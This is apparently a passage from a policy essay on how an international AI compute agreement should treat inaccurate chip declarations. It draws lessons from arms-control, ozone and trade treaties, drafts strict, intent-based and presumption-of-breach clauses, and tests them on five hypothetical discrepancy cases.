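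Chayes and Chayes trace most failures to comply with treaties to ambiguous language, limited capacity and the time social and economic change takes. All three would affect compute declarations, but capacity seems especially relevant. Any government can refrain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, but a government that promises to cut pollution has to change what private companies do. Chayes and Chayes would hold it responsible for failing to pass the necessary laws, but warn that even rich countries can't be sure their regulations will work.

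Their best evidence on reporting comes from the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement to protect the ozone layer. Four years after countries signed it, only about half its members had fully reported their use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals, as required. An expert group found that most of the others were developing countries that could not comply without technical help.

Nuclear reporting shows the same problem. Goldschmidt (2013), in *Serious Deficiencies Exposed by Latest IAEA Safeguards Implementation Report*, uses a leaked report on the IAEA's work in 2012. It lists four states with significant nuclear activities whose accounting reports arrived more than 40 days late:

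| State | Late reports | Share of the state's reports |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | More than 180 | 18% |
| Egypt | 20 | 4% |
| Thailand | 16 | 81% |
| Syria | 2 | 100% |

The IAEA's Board had found Syria in non-compliance a year earlier, but nobody was accusing Brazil or Thailand of hiding a weapons programme. Brazil had by far the most late reports and Syria the fewest, so the number of late reports is a poor guide to which states were under suspicion. The percentage of late reports is not much better, because Thailand's was close to Syria's.

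Failures were even more common among states with an Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors more information and access. Twenty-two of these states sent none of the declarations they owed for the year, another 24 left some out, and 53 more sent some late. That makes 99 states, at a time when about 120 had a protocol in force. If every late or missing declaration had been a breach with a fixed penalty, the agency would have had to penalise most of its cooperative members. The figures are old and mostly concern lateness rather than false entries, so they can't show how often a compute declaration would be wrong. But they suggest that a new secretariat should expect many failures from states with nothing to hide.

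Goldschmidt worries more about states that restrict inspectors' activities or refuse them access without a good reason. He notes that inspectors had met such obstruction in North Korea, Iran, Libya and Syria, all of which the Board later found in non-compliance. They had also met it in South Korea, which the Board did not find in non-compliance, so obstruction does not prove that a state plans to build weapons. But it is a better warning sign than a late form, and an agreement can treat it more severely without frightening away a state whose only problem is a small ministry.

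### The case for enforcement

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, accept that states mostly comply with treaties, even without enforcement, but dispute the conclusion that enforcement is therefore unimportant. Governments choose which treaties to sign, and they may avoid those that they or others would be tempted to break. High compliance may then show only that most treaties require little. Downs and colleagues cite research suggesting that even the Montreal Protocol's cuts were largely ones that polluters were already prepared to make.

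They measure the "depth" of a treaty by how far it requires states to depart from what they would otherwise have done. To show why depth matters, they model two countries that agree to cut their tariffs from 100%. If either country cheats, the other suspends the agreement for a fixed number of periods. A cut of 5% needs a suspension of only two periods, because neither side gains much by cheating. As the cuts get deeper, the gain from cheating grows faster than the benefit of cooperating, so the suspension has to be longer. In their example, even a permanent suspension can't support a cut of more than about 37%.

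In a shallow agreement, where states only have to give notice of large training runs before carrying them out, they gain relatively little by lying, and mild consequences may be enough to keep declarations accurate. A deep agreement, such as the draft by Scher and colleagues, prohibits runs that a state badly wants to carry out. A false declaration is then worth much more to that state, so the expected penalty for concealment should be higher too.

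Downs and colleagues also describe governments that broke a duty on purpose. The Washington Naval Treaty, signed in 1922, limited the size of warships. The Japanese cruiser *Atago* was 20% larger than announced, and so was an Italian cruiser. The American aircraft carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* were close to 36,000 tons, although the limit for carriers converted from battle cruisers was 33,000. The United States failed to detect most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics kept it from responding effectively to some it knew about.

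The treaty illustrates both sides of the argument. The US Navy justified the extra 3,000 tons by citing a clause that allowed added protection against air and submarine attack, so the American case stemmed at least partly from ambiguous wording. Ambiguous wording does not explain why a cruiser weighed a fifth more than its own government said. Downs and colleagues also mention the battleship *Yamato*, which was 95% heavier than announced, but Japan began building it in 1937, after the treaty had expired.

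The two camps even explain the same success differently. For more than 20 years, an international shipping body tried to limit the oil that tankers discharged at sea, but it had little effect because nobody could measure what a captain did in mid-ocean. In 1978 it began to require new tankers to carry separate tanks for ballast water, and nearly all of them complied. Chayes and Chayes emphasise that officials could easily check the tanks. Downs and colleagues reply that ports could detain a ship without the right certificate, and that each day of detention cost its operator about $20,000.

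Both explanations are probably right, and a compute agreement could use both. Officials can check a serial number more easily than a company's estimate of its total computing power. If manufacturers refused to repair or replace any chip missing from the register, the owner would lose money without anyone having to declare its government in breach. Smuggled chips may never return to the manufacturer, so this would mainly encourage careless owners to register their chips.

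The two sides disagree less about accuracy duties than about treaties in general. Chayes and Chayes say that states tolerate late reports as "technical" when reporting is not central to the bargain. Under the Montreal Protocol it was central, and the members worked hard to improve it. Declarations would be even more central to a compute agreement, so by the same argument its members would have little reason to ignore errors. Downs and colleagues' argument requires a penalty large enough to make cheating unprofitable, but it does not require punishing a ministry that made a mistake. An agreement that presumes an inaccurate declaration is a breach, and grades the penalty by fault, could satisfy both sides if the secretariat can usually tell cheating from mistakes.

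### Suspending cooperation after a false alarm

A treaty between two great powers may have no institution that can collect a penalty. Each side's main sanction is then to stop cooperating, and measurement errors can trigger that sanction even when neither side has cheated.

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, analysed this problem for cartels. In their model, firms agree to limit production to keep prices high, but no firm can see how much the others produce. Each sees only the market price, which falls if a firm overproduces but also if demand is weak. The firms therefore agree on a trigger price. When the market price drops below it, they all return to ordinary competition for a fixed time and then resume cooperating.

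In equilibrium no firm cheats, and every firm knows this, but price wars still happen whenever demand is weak enough. The firms can't ignore a low price even when they know nobody cheated, because each of them would then be free to overproduce. They can make price wars rarer and shorter by limiting production less in normal times, which reduces the temptation to cheat but also their profits.

Suppose two honest states both suspend the agreement whenever the secretariat flags either one's declaration. With a margin of 20,000 chips, each has a 2.3% chance of being flagged in any quarter, so the chance that at least one is flagged is about 4.5%. On average, the first wrongful suspension comes after about 22 quarterly reports, or five and a half years. If there were twenty honest states and any single flag suspended the agreement for all of them, it would last about eight months on average.

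The suspension must also be long enough to deter cheating. If a state hides 15,000 chips for one quarter, it gains 20 and raises the chance of a suspension from 4.5% to 32%. If it loses 15 for each quarter of suspension, the suspension must last at least five quarters to make hiding unprofitable. Two states that never cheat would then spend about 18% of the time without an agreement.

The result is much better if the states suspend cooperation only after the accused state has failed to explain the discrepancy. Assume as before that an honest state can explain 90% of its false alarms and a dishonest one 30% of its flags. Each suspension then has to last seven quarters instead of five, but the first wrongful suspension comes after about 55 years on average, and two honest states spend only about 3% of the time without an agreement.

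Governments also have options that the firms in Green and Porter's model lack. Those firms can't single out a suspect, and a price war hurts them all. A group of states can restrict chip sales to one member while the agreement continues for the rest. They can also inspect the suspect's data centres. If an inspection that would probably have found any hidden chips finds none, the others can resume cooperation without encouraging everyone to cheat.

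A government may also decide that a real violation is not worth losing the treaty over. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built an early-warning radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, about 700 kilometres from the nearest border. The 1972 treaty on anti-missile defences allowed such radars only along a country's borders. Chayes and Chayes describe how the United States complained for years and linked the radar to progress on future agreements, but never seriously considered leaving the treaty. The Soviet Union eventually admitted the breach and agreed to dismantle the radar. A finding of breach can therefore be useful even if the response is patient, unless the violation quickly destroys the bargain, as a prohibited training run might.

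Trade negotiators have gone further and kept penalties moderate on purpose. In *Optimal Imperfection?*, Downs and Rocke explain the weak enforcement of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main world trade agreement before 1995, as a response to uncertainty about domestic politics. Governments know that an industry may demand protection so forcefully that they will break the rules. They want penalties high enough to prevent constant violations but low enough to let them break a rule in an emergency and remain members. Moderate penalties suit tariffs because a government can remove a tariff once the emergency has passed. They also suit late compute declarations, but not hidden training runs, which a government can't undo.

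### What opponents do with uncertainty

Governments also have to win support at home for the agreement, and in the United States a treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Daley, drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, argues that "adequate" verification is a political settlement. Engineers can estimate how often a monitoring system will miss a violation, but they can't say how much of that risk a country should accept.

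His example is the attempt to ban all nuclear tests in 1963. Instruments could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the two sides needed inspections. The Soviet Union offered three a year and the United States wanted seven. Neither number came from a scientific calculation. The negotiators had other disagreements, and the treaty they signed that year left underground tests legal.

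Opponents of a full ban also pointed out that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. The technique was real, but they assumed the easiest conditions for a cheat, while supporters of the ban stressed how hard it would be to dig the cavity and keep it secret. Daley expects opponents of a compute agreement to do the same, presenting each conceivable evasion as proof that nobody can verify the agreement. If a government responds by demanding more intrusive checks, the other side becomes more afraid of espionage and restricts access, which leaves more uncertainty for the opponents to exploit.

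Opponents of the agreement would be likely to attack the error margin. With a margin of 20,000 chips, a senator could truthfully say that a rival might hide 15,000 and usually escape a query in any one report. Under a strict rule, the government could easily reply by promising that any unexplained excess above the margin will count as a breach. That promise may help win the vote but cause trouble once the agreement starts. If every false alarm counted as a breach, opponents in the accused country could call the secretariat biased, while opponents elsewhere could accuse that country of cheating.

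Under a lenient rule that requires proof of intent, opponents will ask what happens when the secretariat finds thousands of undeclared chips but no incriminating document. "Nothing" is a bad answer, especially for the states that fear their rivals most. Supporters can give a better one if the treaty lists consequences that do not depend on intent. Daley recommends that the parties agree in advance on graduated consequences, including enhanced inspection and the suspension of reciprocal market access.

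He also suggests that governments, companies and independent scientists test monitoring systems together before negotiating positions harden. They would agree on threat models beforehand, disclose who paid for the tests and report ranges of uncertainty. States could also file practice declarations that carry no penalties. The secretariat would then know how large honest errors are, instead of assuming a figure like the standard deviation of 10,000 chips used here. Opponents could still argue that the remaining risk was too high, but they would find it harder to invent its size. Joint testing can be slow. Scientists spent two decades on the methods later used in the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests, and Daley thinks AI negotiators can't wait that long.

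### Starting leniently and becoming stricter

Many treaties attract members by requiring little at first. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer required countries only to cooperate on research and policy. Two years later, the Montreal Protocol required a 50% cut in the main ozone-destroying chemicals by 2000, and in 1990 its members agreed to eliminate them by the same year. Chayes and Chayes see this as a common way to include states with little money or expertise. A compute agreement could likewise phase in the presumption of breach and add the full penalties last.

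Downs and colleagues might object that states which accept the easy first stage may not accept the later ones. A state with something to hide would readily join an agreement without penalties and then veto any change. The treaty should therefore set the dates for the stricter stages at the start, and require a vote to delay them rather than a vote to begin them. A state that dislikes the later stages may refuse to join, but the others will at least learn this before they have given anything up.

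Downs and colleagues also mention the alternative of admitting only states that can meet a high standard, which might explain why the most demanding agreements often have few members. They say they do not know whether a treaty has to choose between depth and breadth. A small club would suit a compute agreement if its members owned nearly all the chips and could keep the chips inside the club. It would be less suitable if developers could rent chips in a country outside it.

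The timetable could also vary between states. A state with a million H100-equivalents could face the full presumption after a year or two, while one with a few thousand could have longer. But if a state kept its grace period however many chips it imported, a developer could move chips to a state that did not yet face penalties for mistakes. To prevent this, a state should move to the stricter stage as soon as its stock passes a set size, and every state should accept inspections and limits from the start.

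Extra time does little for a ministry that doesn't know how to improve. The Montreal Protocol was the first treaty to give developing countries substantial money towards the extra cost of compliance. The IAEA offered expert missions to countries with weak accounting systems, but Goldschmidt counted only eleven between 2004 and 2009 and found no public mention of any after that. He suspected that many governments did not want more effective or independent nuclear authorities. He proposed that the agency encourage countries with serious deficiencies to request a mission, and use its annual report to name those that did not.

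A compute secretariat could offer similar help by sending staff to help with the first physical count, supplying software for the register and paying part of the cost in poor countries. An honest ministry would have good reason to accept, and a government that turned down free help and kept filing wrong declarations could no longer blame its mistakes on a lack of capacity. The secretariat's advisers would have to be separate from its inspectors, since few ministries will show their worst records to the people who decide whether to accuse them.

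## Writing the clause and testing it on five cases

Once negotiators have settled on a fault standard, they still have to draft the clause, and its exact wording can change which states are in breach. Earlier arms control treaties have useful wording for queries and corrections, but little about fault.

### How existing treaties handle queries and corrections

Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state that receives a query about its compliance has ten days to answer. It must send enough information to settle the doubt, "along with an explanation of how the information provided resolves the matter". A compute agreement could copy the requirement for an explanation, so that a ministry that sent 4,000 pages of invoices would have to say which of them accounted for the missing chips. If the answer is inadequate, the state that asked can seek further clarification through the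 Executive Council, which may call for a factual report from a group of experts. If the doubt remains after 60 days, that state can request a special session of the full membership.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, inspectors who find an ambiguity on site first ask the state's representative to clarify it during the visit. They hand over their preliminary findings in writing within 24 hours of finishing the inspection, and the state can attach comments to the final report. If uncertainties remain, the Director-General asks the state to clarify them. He must inform the Council if that fails or if the facts suggest a breach, so a case reaches the Council in the same way whether the inspectors suspect a violation or cannot tell if there was one.

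None of these steps depends on whether the state was careless or dishonest. The convention reserves sanctions for cases that may cause "serious damage to the object and purpose" of the treaty, according to the notes to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *Article XI Dispute Resolution*.

New START, a treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, had standard forms for reporting changes, which the US Department of Defense publishes. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2020) shows that the treaty could run no later than February 2026, so the forms are now only a model. To report a change in its data, a government gave the type of weapon, its location and unique identifier, the change in number, the new total and the date. One field linked the notice to earlier ones. Another gave the reason for the change "if necessary", but a compute agreement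 that grades penalties by fault should always require the reason. If a New START notice was unclear, the government that received it had to say so, and the sender had to clarify it.

Governments can fail to fill in even well-designed forms. Russia stopped sending its notices, and the US State Department (2023) announced that the United States would withhold its own from 1 June 2023.

Vague wording can also postpone a dispute instead of settling it. Open Nuclear Network (2024) found that the language of the clarification procedure in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty hides different expectations. For example, governments may disagree about when a state has made "every effort" to resolve a concern. A deadline and a list of acceptable evidence would leave less to argue about.

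### Three illustrative clauses

The three clauses below are illustrations, and no government has proposed them. The words in bold are the ones that decide cases.

The strict clause:

> Every 90 days, each Party shall submit an **accurate** register of all AI chips in its territory. A Party that submits an inaccurate register is in breach of this Agreement, whatever the reason for the error.

The intent clause:

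> A Party is in breach of this Agreement if it **knowingly** submits a register with a **material** error in order to conceal AI chips from the technical secretariat.

The presumption clause:

> 1. If the technical secretariat notifies a Party of a **material** discrepancy in its register, the Party is in breach **unless the Party shows** within 65 days that the register was accurate.
> 2. A discrepancy is material if it exceeds the error margin and could leave AI chips outside the inspections or limits in this Agreement.
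> 3. A Party in breach shall pay the standard penalty, reduced to a quarter if the Party shows that it took reasonable care, or tripled if the secretariat proves that the Party meant to conceal the chips.
> 4. A Party that corrects an error before the secretariat **raises the matter** shall pay one tenth of the standard penalty.

All three clauses would use the same error margin of 20,000 H100-equivalents. The margin applies to estimates of a state's total, but not to chips that inspectors have counted. Under the strict and intent clauses, the secretariat has to prove its case on the balance of probabilities.

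### Five discrepancies

Suppose a state declares about 1,000,000 H100-equivalents every 90 days. Each of these discrepancies arises separately:

- Conversion error: The ministry and the inspectors agree on every serial number, but the secretariat converts the list to 1,025,000 H100-equivalents instead of 1,000,000. The ministry says it used the chips' 16-bit speed, whereas the secretariat's table uses their 8-bit speed.
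- Smuggled chips: A whistleblower leads inspectors to 15,000 undeclared chips, measured in H100-equivalents, that a private firm bought from smugglers. The government says it had no idea, and no evidence contradicts it.
- Secret cluster: Satellite images show cooling towers at a military base that draws a steady 40 megawatts, enough for about 40,000 H100-equivalents. The register lists nothing there. The government says the base is secret and refuses every form of inspection.
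- Repeated gap: In eight successive reports, the secretariat's count is higher than the declaration by between 3,000 and 19,000 H100-equivalents, with an average of 12,000. The government says the secretariat counts a few days later than it does.
- Late correction: The secretariat announces an inspection of a data centre. The next day, the ministry adds 22,000 H100-equivalents at that site to its register and says that an audit found them the week before.

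| Case | Strict clause | Intent clause | Presumption clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversion error (25,000) | Breach | No breach | No breach if the error affected no limit |
| Smuggled chips (15,000) | Breach | No breach | Breach; a quarter of the penalty if the ministry took reasonable care |
| Secret cluster (about 40,000) | No breach until inspectors can count the chips | No breach without proof of what is there and why the state left it out | Breach; standard penalty |
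| Repeated gap (average 12,000) | No breach | No breach | No breach |
| Late correction (22,000) | Breach | No breach unless officials knew when they filed and meant to hide the chips | Breach; a tenth of the penalty if the secretariat had not raised the matter |

Under the strict clause, a state is found in breach in three of the five cases. In all three, the inspectors either have the serial numbers or can read them on site. The state that refuses every inspection is not found in breach.

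### What an adjudicator would need to know

The conversion error could easily happen under the draft by Scher and colleagues, which defines an H100-equivalent in two ways, as a speed of 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second and as a "Total Processing Performance" of 15,840. Total Processing Performance is the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each input, so the two definitions agree for an H100 (990 × 16 = 15,840).

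They can differ for other chips. Suppose the state owns 50,000 chips of a model that matches the H100 in 16-bit arithmetic but performs 2,970 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Its Total Processing Performance in 8-bit arithmetic is 2,970 × 8 = 23,760, or 1.5 times the H100's. The chips therefore count as 50,000 H100-equivalents in 16-bit arithmetic or 75,000 in 8-bit arithmetic. For training computation, the draft resolves a similar choice by using "whichever is higher". Adding those words to the definition of an H100-equivalent, and specifying which number formats to compare, would settle this case.

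An adjudicator would need to know when the secretariat published its conversion table. If the table was published after the filing, the ministry broke no rule that existed at the time, and its register was arguably accurate even under the strict clause. If the table was already public, the state is in breach of the strict clause even though it accounted for every chip. Under the presumption clause, the adjudicator would also ask whether anything depended on the total. If the state had a ceiling of 1,010,000 H100-equivalents and used the lower figure to import another 10,000, the error would be material.

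Applying the strict clause to the smuggled chips requires only the inspectors' count. The presumption clause also requires a judgement about what a careful ministry would have noticed, which depends on how the firm housed the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs large cooling equipment. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so such a site would stand out.

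If the firm put all 15,000 chips at one site, the ministry would struggle to show that it took reasonable care. If the firm split them among fifteen sites of 1,000, each would need only the kind of chiller that hospitals and hotels use. One satellite-image classifier that Koopmanschap and Barten cite missed all four data centres below 10 megawatts in its sample, although four is too few to establish a detection limit. A ministry that had compared sales records and inspected a reasonable number of sites could still have missed the chips, and should pay the reduced penalty.

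In the secret cluster case, the secretariat can't prove under the strict clause that the register is wrong, because the base could be running ordinary servers, and Koopmanschap and Barten note that cryptocurrency mines and some factories also draw large, steady loads. Adding a presumption of inaccuracy to the clause would bring back the problem of punishing declarants for measurement noise.

Under the presumption clause, the adjudicator can rule without knowing what is inside the base, but she needs to know how reliable the secretariat's estimate is, what the secretariat asked to see and what the government offered instead. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a useful model, because it requires the final report on a challenge inspection to assess how much access and cooperation the state granted. The government in this example offered nothing, so it would pay the standard penalty. Tripling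 the penalty would require evidence that it wanted to hide the chips from the secretariat and not just from a hostile air force.

The agreement should also specify how far a state's right to secrecy extends. The BWC Ad Hoc Group, which negotiated an inspection protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention that governments never adopted, had two versions of a sentence on this. In one, a state may not use its right to protect security information to conceal evasion of its obligations "not to engage in activities prohibited under the Convention". The other has "nor" instead of "not". This may be only a typing error, but it widens the rule from hiding prohibited activities to hiding the evasion of any obligation, which would include the duty to declare. A government with a lawful but undeclared cluster might win a dispute under the first wording and would probably lose under the second.

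Whether the late correction earns the discount depends on what the inspection notice contained. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an ordinary notice gives the site and the type of inspection but need not describe any suspicion. A request for a challenge inspection must include the information behind the concern. The state may receive that request only 12 hours before the inspectors land, so a correction filed the next day could arrive after they do. If the notice in the example mentioned missing chips, the secretariat had already raised the matter and the state loses the discount. If it announced a routine visit, the presumption clause as written gives the state the full discount, even though inspectors were about to read the serial numbers.

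The drafter could close this gap by treating a notice as raising the matter for every chip at the named site. The state would keep its discount for chips elsewhere, and for chips at that site if it could prove it had found the error before the notice. The adjudicator would want to see the audit file and evidence of its date, such as a hash the ministry had filed earlier.

The timing of a correction alone proves little. An honest ministry that receives ten inspection notices a year and files two corrections on random days has about a 5% chance of filing one the day after a notice. With twenty such ministries, this would happen about once a year. Officials may also find errors because they are preparing for a visit. The intent clause needs different evidence, because a correction does not show what officials knew when they filed the original register.

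### A margin with no rule for repeated errors

All three clauses give the same bad result for the repeated gap. Each difference is within the margin, so the government never has to explain any of them, even though the pattern is very unlikely to be due to chance. If the errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 10,000, the average of eight has a standard deviation of about 3,500. An honest state would then have an average gap of 12,000 or more in only about one in 2,900 eight-report periods.

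But the errors may not be independent. If each declaration starts from the previous total, a ministry that forgets one warehouse will repeat the mistake in every report, so eight gaps may be evidence of only one error. The government's explanation about counting dates could also be true, and purchase records would help test it. A four-day delay would explain the whole gap if the state buys 270,000 H100-equivalents a quarter, but only a tenth of it if the state buys 27,000. A gap caused by counting dates should be larger in quarters with more deliveries, while a fixed hidden stock would add the same amount to every gap.

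The drafter could repair the presumption clause by adding a sentence:

> A discrepancy is also material if the difference between the secretariat's count and the register, averaged over eight successive reports, exceeds half the error margin. The secretariat shall treat it as one discrepancy.

If errors are independent, an honest state would have an average excess of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents in about 0.2% of eight-report periods. A state hiding 12,000 would exceed that level in about 71% of them. A test that required eight gaps in the same direction would miss such a state about 62% of the time, because random errors would break the run. Eight reports take two years, so the secretariat would also need a test over a shorter period.

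### A fault test that does not say whose knowledge counts

The intent clause contains the word "knowingly" but does not define whose knowledge counts. Suppose the smuggled-chips case were slightly different. A customs officer took a bribe to let the chips into the country, a ministry clerk noticed that the firm had not filed a return, and an army office was renting computing time from the firm. But the minister who signed the register knew none of this.

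The state is not in breach if only the minister's knowledge counts, but the result is unclear even if any official's knowledge counts. The customs officer knew about the chips but may never have heard of the register. The clerk knew that a return was missing but not that the firm had any chips. The army office knew the firm had chips but may have assumed that it had declared them. Between them they had enough information to see that the register was false, but perhaps none of them realised it. The clause does not specify whether an adjudicator may combine what they knew.

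A definition would remove most of the doubt:

> A Party acts knowingly if, when it submits the register, any of its officials or members of its armed forces knows of AI chips that the register omits, or has deliberately avoided learning of them.

One drawback is that this wording counts the bribed customs officer, even though he was deceiving his own government. But excluding corrupt officials altogether would let any government blame one of them for a deliberate omission. A compromise would be to exclude an official who hid the chips for private gain, but only if the government investigates and prosecutes him.

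The same problem arises with the words "in order to conceal" and with the triple penalty in the presumption clause. The customs officer wanted money and the firm wanted chips, but the army office may have wanted a place to train a model without inspectors noticing. The drafter should require the knowledge and the purpose to belong to the same person or office. Otherwise, an adjudicator could combine an honest clerk's knowledge with a smuggler's motive and find that the state had planned a deception.
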